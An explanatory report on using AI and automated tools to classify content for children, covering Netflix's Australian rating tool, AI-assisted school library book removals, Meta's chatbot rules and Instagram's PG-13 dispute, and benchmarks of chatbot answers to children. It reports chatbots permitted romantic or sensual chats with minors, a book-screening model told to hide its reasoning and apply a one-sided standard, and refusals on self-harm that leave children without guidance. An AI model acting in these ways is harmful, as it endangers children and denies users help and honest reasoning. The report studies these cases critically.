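The Netflix arrangement has had advantages that much of the internet lacks. A film is finished before anyone rates it, so its description stays accurate, whereas a livestream or comment thread keeps changing. The classification guidelines have had no major update since 1995, and the wider scheme did not change during either audit, so Netflix had a fairly stable standard to meet. The law also determines which rating stands when the tool and the Board disagree.

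Changes to the standard make all of this harder. When the Board revised its rules for consumer advice, Netflix needed more than four months in 2023 to update its tool. A much larger revision is now under discussion. The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2026), a review by the research organisations Social Research Centre and Mettlesome, contains 22 proposals. They include adding a PG13 category, raising MA 15+ to MA 16+, and replacing the vague element "themes" with sexual violence, suicide, discrimination and scariness.

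The reviewers surveyed 318 people, ran an online discussion group, held workshops in Brisbane and Sydney, and interviewed more than 35 expert and industry groups. In September 2025 they tested the ideas on 802 adults and 218 children aged 8 to 17. Most adults considered warnings about sexual violence, self-harm and suicide extremely important, and cared less about nudity or scariness. More than half of the children said the rating symbols were only sometimes helpful. Checking the tool's ratings against the Board's could not have revealed these views, because the Board's priorities might match the tool's but differ from the public's.

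The Minister for Communications invited responses to the proposals until 4 May 2026. Free TV (2026), which represents commercial broadcasters, saw no convincing evidence that PG13 or MA 16+ would benefit audiences. The Board opposed both, though it would accept PG13 if industry and the public overwhelmingly wanted it. It pointed out that adding a category would mean resetting the thresholds for those around it. The tools would then need new logic, and the old audits would be little evidence of how well the tools applied it.

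The review also proposed that industry classify its own content by default, supported by more automated tools, with the Board rating titles only in rare circumstances. This fits poorly with the review's own survey, in which almost nine in ten Australians wanted an independent panel to classify content, although about half also supported a role for industry. Some of those who wanted a panel might accept one that sets the standard and audits the tools, but the question was about who should classify content, and most were probably not picturing a panel that rates almost nothing.

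The Classification Board rejected self-classification as the default and wants companies to still be able to choose between the Board, an accredited classifier and a tool. It supports wider use of tools in principle, if someone checks their quality. Both industry and the Board have an interest in the outcome. Industry would save time and fees, while the Board has already lost much of its work, with income from classification applications falling by 42% in 2024–25.

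## School libraries that used AI to screen books

Each American and British school or district decides what its pupils may borrow from the library, because neither country has an equivalent of Australia's Classification Board to rate the books. Some have used AI to help. In 2023, administrators in Mason City, Iowa, asked ChatGPT about some 50 books and removed the 19 that it flagged. In late 2025, a secondary school in Salford, England, listed more than 130 titles as possibly unsuitable and gave reasons written by an AI tool. New Braunfels, Texas, began reviewing its entire collection the same autumn and used AI in the review.

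### Mason City's question to ChatGPT

The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 496* (2023) allows school libraries to hold only "age-appropriate" material, which it defines by two tests. The first, a standard, requires material to suit the cognitive, emotional and behavioural capacity typical of an age group. The second, which is much closer to a rule, bars descriptions or depictions of a "sex act", a term that Iowa's code defines elsewhere. From January 2024, a teacher or superintendent who knowingly broke the law could face a disciplinary hearing after an initial warning.

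The Mason City school district in Iowa has about 3,500 students, nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom collections. Bridgette Exman, its assistant superintendent, explained how the district screened books in a 2023 *New York Times* essay. Administrators combined several lists of commonly challenged books, removed those challenged for reasons other than sexual content, and kept the ones the district owned. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that about 50 remained. Administrators asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description of a sex act. It answered yes for 19, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's account of high school football in Texas.

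Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* quotes Exman calling age-appropriateness "pretty subjective" and the sex-act test "more objective". Smithsonian magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I.* reports that staff would still judge whether books were age-appropriate. The district therefore used AI for the factual question about sex acts and left the judgment about age-appropriateness to people, much as Citron recommended for government agencies.

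Iowa's law limited what staff could decide. Under its definition, a book that describes a sex act cannot be age-appropriate, whatever its merits and whether the reader is six or seventeen. Staff could use the age-appropriateness standard to remove more books, but not to keep one that described a sex act. Pat Hamilton, the superintendent, told Pendharkar that the district would risk breaking the law even if a review committee voted to keep such a book.

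ChatGPT's answers contained some of the judgement that the law excluded, so the administrators had to ignore those parts. In ABC 6 News' *Mason City schools using A.I. to comply with state law*, Exman said the chatbot almost always answered "yes but", adding that a scene had a literary purpose or depended on its context.

### Checking ChatGPT's answers

ChatGPT was wrong about three of the 19 books it flagged, as Exman acknowledged. Sherman Alexie's novel *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, *Friday Night Lights* and Lois Duncan's thriller *Killing Mr. Griffin* contained no description of a sex act, and the district put all three back. The rate of missed violations is unknown, because Exman describes no check of the more than 30 books that ChatGPT cleared.

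The district gave ChatGPT only the books' titles, so the model answered from whatever it had learned about each book in training. That may well have included arguments about banning the book. If so, a book's reputation could have influenced ChatGPT's answer about what the book contains.

ChatGPT's answers also changed from one attempt to the next. When Popular Science asked which of the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", ChatGPT named only four. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the question was broader than the district's and left room for judgement about how explicit the scenes were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found stronger evidence when its reporter asked whether *Friday Night Lights* depicted or described a sexual act. This was almost the district's question, and ChatGPT correctly answered no. The district might have caught the earlier wrong answer with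 little effort by asking the same question several times and reading the books that got conflicting answers.

The district's quick checks did not catch the problem. Administrators showed the list to the teacher librarian, and nothing on it surprised her. Hamilton compared it with BookLooks, a website where parents review books for content they object to. Both checks could confirm that a title had a reputation for sexual content, but all the books on the list had that reputation, so it would have looked plausible even if many of the AI's answers had been wrong.

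Looking for the actual passages worked better. Exman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash*, 2023) that staff could use BookLooks and Common Sense Media, another review service, to verify passages for 13 of the 19 books. For the other six, he said, they either read the whole book or used detailed summaries to find the relevant sections.

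Even this factual question requires some interpretation, because somebody has to decide how much detail makes a description. A federal court blocked the book provision in December 2023, but an appeals court made it enforceable again in April 2026 while the case continues (Iowa Public Radio, *Appeals court permits enforcement of 2023 law on school programs, books*, 2026). *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* (Jensen, 2026) reports that at least nine districts then removed George Orwell's *1984*, and that some books one district considers illegal remain on the shelves in another. Jensen campaigns against the law and thinks many districts have gone further than it requires. But careful readers could also disagree about whether the law covers *1984*, because its love scenes leave out most of the detail.

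### The list in Salford

The Salford case began with one book in November 2025, when the headteacher saw Laura Bates's *Men Who Hate Women*, a study of extreme misogyny, among the librarian's reading recommendations. The headteacher ordered it out of the library on the grounds that it would expose pupils to misogynistic beliefs. According to Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026), the librarian had bought it for the oldest pupils after safeguarding training about incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women. No pupil had borrowed it. The librarian moved it to the staff library.

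Staff then took other books from the shelves and closed the library. The school told the librarian to remove anything not written for children, anything with themes that might upset them, and anything that could be inappropriate or a safeguarding risk. It did not define "inappropriate". She spent a day removing 15 to 20 books, including biographies of Second World War airmen, which she removed because they were not children's books.

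The school also reported her to the local authority as a safeguarding risk and opened a case against her for gross misconduct. She went on sick leave and then resigned, which ended the school's case but not the authority's. In January 2026 the authority upheld the complaint, finding that she had caused no direct harm but had failed to follow safeguarding procedures. Caroline Roche, who chairs a professional group for school librarians, told Index that the finding meant the librarian would never work in a school again.

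The school's spreadsheet of suspect books had 193 entries, or more than 130 titles if each series counts once. The reason listed for Reni Eddo-Lodge's *Why I'm No Longer Talking to White People About Race* was "race, discrimination", and for Nicholas Sparks's *The Notebook* it was "romantic drama about enduring love and memory loss". In a document that Index saw, the school acknowledged that AI had generated the categorisation, which the document's writer considered "broadly accurate".

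The Mill's *Revealed* identified the school as the Lowry Academy, which said that it did not recognise the librarian's account and had not banned books. It said it had audited the library after concerns that some books were unsuitable, sorted the books by age group and returned all but a very small number, which it considered inappropriate even for older pupils.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Index described what left the shelves in November and the school described the situation by March. Index said it was unclear what had happened to most of the books since then. There was also a reasonable case for sorting by age, since the school's pupils are 11 to 16 and the list included adult novels and *The Crow*, a graphic novel in which a woman is raped and killed. The librarian had already been keeping *The Crow* near her desk and warning those who borrowed it.

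### Reasons for a decision already made

AI clearly wrote reasons for removing books in Salford, but it is less clear that AI chose the books. The headteacher objected to *Men Who Hate Women* before any known use of AI. Elliott acknowledges in *Librarian 'gobsmacked' after school uses AI to remove 200 books from shelves*, despite the headline, that nobody outside the school knows whether AI was involved in selecting the rest of the list.

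This matters because using a tool to make a decision is different from using it to justify one already made. A tool helps to decide if a different answer would have changed the outcome. ChatGPT helped to decide in Mason City, where a book stayed on the shelf if the answer was "no". If the Salford staff chose the books first and then asked for reasons, the answers were unlikely to keep any book on the shelf, because a chatbot can find a troubling theme in almost any novel.

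Some of the evidence suggests that the school used AI to justify choices it had already made. The entry for Terry Pratchett's *Soul Music* contained a warning that the book "may include" sexual material, violence, abuse, substance misuse or distressing themes. That wording would fit nearly any book for adults, so it cannot explain why the school picked this one. The librarians' group said that none of it was true of *Soul Music*. According to one of the school's own reports, several books seemed to have been removed because of assumptions about their themes or because the safeguarding lead had classed them as adult. However, a chatbot asked to sort the whole catalogue might have produced similar wording, so the evidence is inconclusive.

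It also doesn't help much that the reasons were "broadly accurate". *Twilight* does contain romance and vampire violence, as listed in the spreadsheet, but so do many books that schools lend to teenagers. The description is factual, but the school needed a judgement about whether a fourteen-year-old should be able to borrow the book.

The wording of a request to an AI can largely determine the answer. Stroshane (2026) illustrates this in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, written for the American Library Association, by asking ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of *All Boys Aren't Blue*, a memoir by George Johnson that campaigners want removed. A school that sincerely wanted help deciding could ask for the case for and against every book, including those it expected to keep, but it would still have to weigh the answers itself.

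Some campaigners have built software that screens books by a one-sided standard. Off the Kuff's *Using AI to ban books* quotes 404 Media's description of BLOCKADE, a program that uses a commercial language model to analyse a book's full text. Its instructions define educational inappropriateness as "content offensive to conservative values" and tell the model not to explain its decisions. The user gets a report to attach to a formal challenge. Unlike ChatGPT in Mason City, BLOCKADE has the book's text, but analysing the full text does not correct a slanted definition.

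Just Security's *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous* argues that AI lets decision-makers escape accountability by making their decisions look objective. This concern fits Salford better than Mason City, where Exman publicly explained her method under her own name. In Salford, a headteacher's dislike of one book led to a spreadsheet of impersonal reasons while the school was accusing the librarian of stocking inappropriate material. It is unclear whether those reasons influenced the local authority, which discussed only a few of the titles.

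### New Braunfels and its 1,500 books

Texas's Senate Bill 13, in force since September 2025, prohibits "harmful", "indecent" or "profane" material in school libraries. These tests depend partly on local community values, so they leave much more to judgement than Iowa's sex-act test does. In October the New Braunfels school board closed its middle and high school libraries and ordered a review of more than 195,000 books and other resources. The law did not require closures (KERA News, 2025), and the board reopened the libraries after a public outcry.

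The district initially flagged 81 titles and listed them on a web page for parents. By March 2026 its public list had grown to about 450, but KSAT (2026) reported that the district's records showed many more. The Texas Freedom to Read Project, a campaign group, had obtained those records through a public records request. According to K-12 Dive, the district had removed or restricted about 1,500 books, or moved them to older readers, since June 2025, and had reviewed or planned to review more than 3,000 with AI. The San Antonio Current counted more than 800 of the 1,500 in middle schools and about 600 in high schools.

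The 1,500 removed books are less than 1% of the collection, but they include three Jane Austen titles and the memoirs of two American presidents. The records start a few weeks before the governor signed the bill, so some of the removals may have been routine. The records also don't show how many of the books were removed after AI flagged them.

The district has not publicly identified its software. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive only that internal tools and outside vendors' products flag titles that may need more evaluation. Bookmarked, which at least 150 Texas districts use, is one example of such a product, though there is no evidence that New Braunfels used it. Bookmarked's chief executive, Steve Wandler, said in 2026 that the current version did not search the books' contents. It compared titles with online criticism and lists of books banned elsewhere. A version that examines content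 was due in August.

A tool like this can spread removals from one district to another. When one district removes a book, the book goes on a list, and another district may then review it because it is listed. Bookmarked draws on lists that PEN America, a free speech organisation, compiles to oppose bans. Wandler said he shared the concern that districts would keep removing the same books. Mason City's method had the same weakness because it started from lists of books challenged elsewhere.

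In New Braunfels, the district formally makes the final decision, marking each flagged title as compliant or noncompliant (Community Impact, 2025). The district has not said who evaluates the titles or whether that person reads them. At four hours a book, reading 1,500 books would take one person about three years of full-time work, so staff probably did not read most of them in full.

### Who could change the outcome

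| | Mason City | Salford | New Braunfels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who framed the question | Legislators wrote the test and administrators put it to ChatGPT | The headteacher and senior staff | Legislators set broad standards and the district chose how to search |
| Whether anyone read the books | Staff read all or part of six flagged books | Apparently not in several cases | Unclear, and unlikely for most |
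| Whether the librarian could overrule the output | Administrators consulted her but made the decision | No, and the school was investigating her | No sign that librarians could |
| How a reader or author could object | Parents could use a formal process for challenging books, and one author protested in the press | Librarians sent comments on the list | Public protest reopened the libraries |

No librarian in the three cases had clear authority to keep a book. In New Braunfels, librarians used to review new books alone, but the board must now approve every purchase and donation, as a district official told Community Impact (2025). In Salford, the librarians' group annotated the spreadsheet and sent it back to the school as part of the librarian's defence, but the school did not respond when the group tried to talk to it.

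Readers had little power either. Mason City's reconsideration process was designed for people who wanted a book removed, and no parent had used it in 20 years, according to *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (Schmidt, 2023). Two high school students sat on the committee that heard such cases until the new law barred students from serving. In New Braunfels, some removals were missing from the public list, so readers could hardly contest them.

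Mason City schools lifted their ban on Bissinger's book in large part because he complained publicly, according to *“Friday Night Lights” no longer banned in Mason City schools* (Hlas, 2023). But public complaints work best for authors whom newspapers will quote. Staff found the other two mistakes because they checked all 19 books, including those nobody had complained about.

### Too many books to read

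Mason City's administrators had a new legal duty, little time before the school year and no guidance from the state. Exman argues that they used AI to keep books, since it cleared more than 30 they had feared might be questionable. They also left alone books that people had challenged over race or gay characters. Their three mistakes among 19 removals look mild compared with what happened elsewhere in Iowa, where, Exman wrote, administrators told teachers to remove any book they had not read or could not fully remember. One of her former students was left with three of five bookcases empty.

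Using ChatGPT compares less favourably with reading the books. People had already reduced Mason City's list to about 50 books, so ChatGPT did not search thousands of volumes. Reading 50 books at eight hours each would take 400 hours, and less in practice because a reader can stop at the first sex act. Hamilton also knew that penalties would not start until January. Still, administrators who disliked the law understandably did not want to spend 400 hours enforcing it.

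The argument from scale is much stronger in Texas, where New Braunfels's secondary schools alone had more than 50,000 titles. Administrators there told a journalist interviewed by Texas Standard that AI saves time for teachers and librarians. When people handle a challenge, it takes four to eight weeks, and the book stays off the shelf during that time, according to Community Impact's *New Braunfels Edition* (2025). But if AI saves staff time on the search, they have less excuse for not reading the books it flags. The Salford school had no comparable deadline. It cited government guidance on safeguarding and sex education, but England has no statutory guidance for school libraries.

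PEN America called Mason City's use of ChatGPT "deeply misguided" and said that such tools can miss context and intent. In Mason City, ChatGPT mentioned context but the law made it irrelevant, so context was not the main problem there. The objection applies more strongly to "indecent" in Texas or "inappropriate" in Salford. Index on Censorship objects mainly to the removals and to the use of safeguarding procedures against a librarian, which it fears will frighten others into censoring their own shelves. Those objections would still apply if the Salford staff had written every reason without AI.

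Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that Mason City should have followed its existing policy and consulted librarians and educators, even if this took longer. Librarians and educators who read the books would probably have caught the three mistakes, but they could not have kept the other 16 in the libraries, however highly they valued them, without asking the district to break the law.

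## Meta's standards for teenagers: chatbot rules and the PG-13 label

Iowa's legislators wrote their test for school books in public, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wrote its rules on what chatbots could say to children in an internal document. The public learned what the rules allowed only when Reuters reported on them in August 2025. Two months later, Meta announced that it would use the PG-13 film rating, which most American parents already knew, to guide what teenagers see on Instagram.

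### The chatbot rules and who approved them

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's chatbots. The Reuters report, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, found that the rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and praise of a child's looks, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

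Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta declined to share the revised version.

Several departments approved the passages, either because they missed a mistake or because they found deliberate wording acceptable, so approval by senior people did little to ensure that the rules were sound.

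Court filings make a simple oversight harder to believe, because Meta's staff had been arguing about romantic chatbots since early 2024. According to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, safety staff objected to chatbots built for romantic companionship. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the AI division's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought sexualised companions were unwise. Meta accused New Mexico, which filed the documents, of cherry-picking, and said they showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg, and the messages Reuters quoted do not show who put the examples into the rules.

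So the people responsible for child safety could object to the rules but not decide them. Parents and outside specialists had never seen the rules, so they had no chance to object. Reuters' list of approvers names neither group, though Meta may have consulted people who are not on it. In a September letter, Senator Markey's office (2025) asked Zuckerberg how the company had produced and approved the document, and how examples got into it.

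The examples matter because a bad one in training guidelines can affect every conversation of that kind, while a moderator who misjudges a post makes one mistake. Meta's chatbots were producing troubling material themselves, which Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters is different from allowing a user to post it.

### What Meta, the courts and OpenAI did next

Meta changed its chatbots in 2025 to block romantic conversations and discussion of self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reports that the suspension coincided with the start of a trial in New Mexico, and that Meta later decided to let parents see what topics their children discuss with its AI.

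A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026 for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the products. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that Meta must prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The order lasts five years. It covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta plans to appeal, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the judge did not order changes to the recommendation algorithm, which ranks other people's posts, because that would affect the content on the platform.

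In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage support from people offline. Models should treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and should avoid romantic roleplay with them, which Meta's rules had allowed. The American Psychological Association commented on a draft. OpenAI was under pressure too. As *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* recounts, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son.

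Because the principles are public, parents can object to them without waiting for a leak, and researchers can check a chatbot's conversations against them. Publishing the principles doesn't make the models follow them, though, and "treat teens like teens" leaves about as much to judgement as "age-appropriate" does.

### How American parents rate a film

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big film studios, runs the American ratings board. A PG-13 rating strongly cautions parents that some material may be inappropriate for children under 13, but it does not restrict admission. The next level, R, requires under-17s to bring a parent or adult guardian.

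The board employs ten parents, according to *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026). Each has a child between five and fifteen when they join, and none may have other ties to the entertainment industry. They screen about three films a day, and at least five of them must see a film before the board can rate it (NBC Los Angeles). Each rater then votes for a rating and gives reasons, a senior rater leads a discussion, and a simple majority decides, according to the Motion Picture Association's *Frequently asked questions*.

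Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the raters choose the rating they believe most American parents would think right, rather than going by what they would let their own children watch. The MPA also surveys parents to keep up with changes in their views.

The board combines a rule with a standard when it rates swearing. One use of the harsher sexual swear words requires at least a PG-13, and a second use requires an R. But two thirds of the raters can vote to keep the film at PG-13 if they think most parents would accept the words in context.

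A producer or distributor who dislikes a rating can appeal, but only for the next less restrictive one. Most members of the appeals board come from studios and cinema companies. Overturning a rating takes a two-thirds vote, and members may vote to overturn only if they believe the rating is clearly wrong. Parents who think a rating is too lenient have no equivalent appeal, so the process can only correct ratings that are too strict.

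### What Instagram took from the film ratings

Instagram puts users under 18 into Teen Accounts by default, and they need a parent's permission to leave the standard content setting. In October 2025, Meta said PG-13 ratings would guide this setting. It compared its guidelines with the film criteria and began to hide, or stop recommending, posts with strong language, certain risky stunts and cannabis paraphernalia. Automated systems apply the guidelines, with some human review.

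Meta could not simply copy the film rule on swearing, because it is meant for a film of about two hours. A teenager who watches fifteen-second clips for an hour sees 240 of them, and could hear 240 strong swear words if each clip may contain one. If the whole hour may contain only one, the software has to keep count across clips made by different people. Liz Arcamona, Instagram's product policy director, told Jacobs and Holtermann that the company chose a middle ground, in which it avoids recommending posts with strong swearing but doesn't hide them completely.

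Meta also had to decide how to treat stunts. A PG-13 film can show Tom Cruise riding a motorcycle off a cliff, but parents worry more about amateur tricks that a teenager might copy, so Instagram stopped recommending posts showing such tricks. Its rules on near-nudity and violence were already stricter than PG-13. Meta's staff had therefore written a new policy with PG-13 in mind instead of applying PG-13 directly.

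The comparison works even less well for chatbots, because film ratings were designed for what a child watches, not for something that talks to the child. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) extends the standard to chatbots, saying that their replies should not feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. But a PG-13 film can show two teenagers falling in love, and a chatbot that spoke the same lines to a fourteen-year-old would be doing much what Meta's withdrawn rules had allowed.

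Meta collected more than three million ratings of real Instagram posts from parents and used them to refine its guidelines. It also began testing a way for parents who use its supervision tools to flag a post they want hidden from teenagers. Staff review the post and tell the parent the outcome. The film board offers parents no similar way to ask for more restriction.

Still, three million ratings are few compared with the number of posts. If five parents rated each post, the minimum for a film, the ratings would cover 600,000 posts. Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* puts the number of short posts that need moderating at hundreds of millions a day.

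### The dispute over the label

The MPA objected on the day of the announcement, saying that Meta had not contacted it beforehand. Two weeks later it sent a cease-and-desist letter. TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’* quotes the letter's central argument, that Instagram's restrictions "literally cannot be" guided by PG-13 because Meta does not follow the ratings board's process. Parents on the board watch a whole film, weigh its elements in context and reach a consensus, whereas Meta appeared to rely heavily on AI. The MPA's lawyer, Naresh Kilaru, also wrote that parents unhappy with Meta's automated decisions would begin to doubt film ratings.

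Meta replied that it had never claimed the ratings board would assess Instagram posts. It said that parents already knew what PG-13 meant and that the comparison gave them a better idea of what their teenagers would see. It also argued that trademark law allowed it to refer to the rating by name.

The two sides settled on 31 March 2026. According to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 from 15 April. It also agreed to a disclaimer that the MPA had not worked on the settings, does not endorse them and does not rate Instagram posts. The disclaimer adds that Meta's moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board". Meta had already replaced "guided by PG-13" with "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" in December.

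Meta's content policies stayed the same. The agreement settled how Meta may use the name, but not whether software can apply the standard.

### Whether a classifier can inherit the standard

In one sense the MPA is right, because a PG-13 rating is a decision by a particular board, and software that predicts the decision has not issued a rating. But Meta's phrase was "guided by", which is a weaker claim. A father could be guided by PG-13 when choosing videos for his daughter without having a panel review them.

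The MPA's own rules also weaken its argument. They define the right rating as the one most American parents would choose, so the board's discussion is a way of estimating views that parents hold independently of the board. If a classifier could estimate those views equally well, parents who rely on the label would get the same information.

Techdirt doubts that the board's process deserves much deference. It argues that the ratings are inconsistent, allowing hours of violence at PG-13 but not nudity, and that the studios created them to avoid government regulation. The Motion Picture Association conceded in *G is for Golden* (2018) that ratings are "inherently imperfect". Techdirt's more important objection is that no single company should set one threshold for teenagers in Kansas, Berlin and Lagos. Meta partly addresses this by offering stricter and looser settings, though it still decides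 what each setting allows.

But deliberation does more than estimate an average, because one rater can change the others' votes by pointing out that a scene is a joke. The two-thirds exception for swearing is for cases where the usual rule gives a silly result. A classifier trained on past votes can learn from such exceptions, but it may miss a new one that five parents discussing the film would notice.

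The evidence that Instagram has matched parents' views is weak. In September 2025, Meta asked parents in the United States and Britain to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, and fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by a majority of parents. That is encouraging, but a post that 45% of parents thought unsuitable would still count as suitable. A teenager who sees 200 posts a day could see up to four that most parents would consider inappropriate. The parents reviewed only recommended posts, so the figure excludes any that Instagram wrongly hid.

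Meta also commissioned a test from Alice, an online safety company. According to Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds* (2026), Instagram accounts on the default setting saw 68% less mature content than teenagers' accounts on an unnamed competitor, and accounts on the stricter setting saw 96% less. The mature content they did see was milder than that in films rated 13+. The test is good evidence that Instagram is stricter than the competitor but weak evidence that it applies the film standard, because a service that hid nearly everything would score even better.

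The test also found that Meta's policy restricted videos of "subway surfing", riding on the outside of a train, but did not mention the newer trend of "car surfing". Rules tend to leave gaps like this, whereas five parents would surely have treated the two alike. Meta restricted car surfing after Alice's researchers found the gap.

Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, reports on a more independent study in which researchers tested 86 safety features for young users on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They judged that 51 either did not protect users properly or were too hard to find. The platforms dispute some of the findings, and the researchers did not test parental controls.

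A fairer test of Meta's original claim would start with a random sample of posts, including hidden ones. Two panels of parents, recruited like the film board, would separately watch the posts, discuss them and vote without knowing the classifier's decisions. If the classifier agreed with each panel about as often as the panels agreed with each other, and was not much stricter or more lenient than they were, the film standard would have carried over to single posts. Australia's audits of the Netflix tool could not make this comparison because they used only one panel. Parents would also have to judge whole sessions, since an hour of 240 clips can be unacceptable even if each clip is acceptable on its own.

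### How models answer children

A chatbot's answer can also be good for an adult but bad for a child. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) built KID-Bench, a test for conversations with children aged seven to eleven. They wrote 500 questions, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, and put them to 13 models in three versions. The first gave no sign that a child was asking, the second added a hint, such as a story about a school friend's drawing, and the third gave the child's age range in the model's instructions.

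Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. When the prompts gave no sign of a child, the tested models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. A hint raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

The low scores without a hint are partly unfair, since an adult asking the same question might find an answer meant for a child patronising. But they show that much of the problem is knowing who is asking. A rule for teenagers, however carefully written, doesn't protect a fifteen-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult.

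Refusing to answer was not always safe either. When the question concerned self-harm and contained no hint, 83.8% of answers included a refusal without adequate guidance. Of 65 answers about a parent or relative who might be harming the child, about a quarter contained unqualified advice to turn to a parent or family member. That could be dangerous in these cases, even though talking to a trusted adult is usually good advice for a nine-year-old.

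The choice of scoring model also involved a value judgement. Arif and colleagues compared seven models and picked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its consistency, valid outputs and low cost. It was also the strictest on average. They acknowledge that strictness is not the same as accuracy, but consider it useful where missing an unsafe answer may be worse than flagging an acceptable one. Setting a moderation threshold involves the same weighing of errors, and a parent who worries more about unhelpful answers might prefer a different scoring model.

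### Why agreement among models is not agreement with parents

*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how six models respond when told that the user is a teenager. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, gave no inappropriate answers to 43 requests about subjects such as drugs and sex. But 80% of its answers to 75 ordinary requests for films or series were inappropriate, often because it recommended titles rated R or TV-MA, the television rating for mature audiences.

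Most of the models were more careful when the request included a warning word. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of inappropriate answers fell from 59% to 16% when the teenager asked for "explicit" films or series instead of, say, popular ones. The models that became more careful seemed to react to the word more than to the user's age. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 33% to 91%. All six models are small or mid-sized, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

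A model also decided which answers were inappropriate. To check it, Misra and colleagues had three models from different companies judge the same set of Qwen3.5-27B's answers. The judges agreed 85.3% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.694. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If 85.3% is the average agreement between pairs of judges, chance alone would produce about 52%. The judges then achieved about 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance ((0.853 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69), which researchers usually call substantial.

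But kappa corrects only for agreement by chance, not for agreement that comes from following the same instructions. The instructions required every judge to treat any recommendation rated R, TV-MA or "Mature" as inappropriate for users aged 13 to 17. For many answers, the judges therefore only had to remember a film's rating, which is a factual question. The parents on the film board had already judged suitability, and the researchers adopted their judgement when they wrote the instructions.

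The instructions are also stricter than the board's R rating, which lets a fifteen-year-old see a film with a parent and a seventeen-year-old see it alone. Suppose a chatbot recommends 100 R-rated films to seventeen-year-olds, and most parents would accept 40 of the recommendations. Three judges who follow the instructions perfectly will all reject all 100, so they will always agree with one another but will agree with most parents on only 60.

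Misra and colleagues report no ratings by parents, so their study measures how consistently models apply a given standard, but not whether parents share it. There are only a few hundred answers, so asking parents of teenagers to rate them would be fairly easy. Their ratings would also show how much parents disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge could match them.

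## Recommending videos to children: YouTube Kids and its alternatives

Instagram's rules for teenagers are written for users who are at least 13. Many younger children watch YouTube, which has run a separate app for them, YouTube Kids, since 2015. A film board or a school judges a work once, but a video app has to select another video every few minutes, or every few seconds if the videos are short.

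### From the catalogue to the next video

A children's video service first builds a catalogue of videos that can appear. A recommender then ranks them for each child, largely by predicting what the child will watch. YouTube Kids takes its catalogue from the main site, using software to filter individual videos and rules that cover whole channels. For example, a YouTube spokesperson quoted in WTOP News' *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from ‘AI slop’ videos* (2026) said that the app limits AI-generated content to "a small set of high-quality channels".

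An unsuitable video in the catalogue does little harm if the recommender never shows it. Recommending one is more serious when autoplay is on. A parent nearby can look at the thumbnails when a child searches, but autoplay starts the next video without anyone choosing it, and a three-year-old may not know how to stop it.

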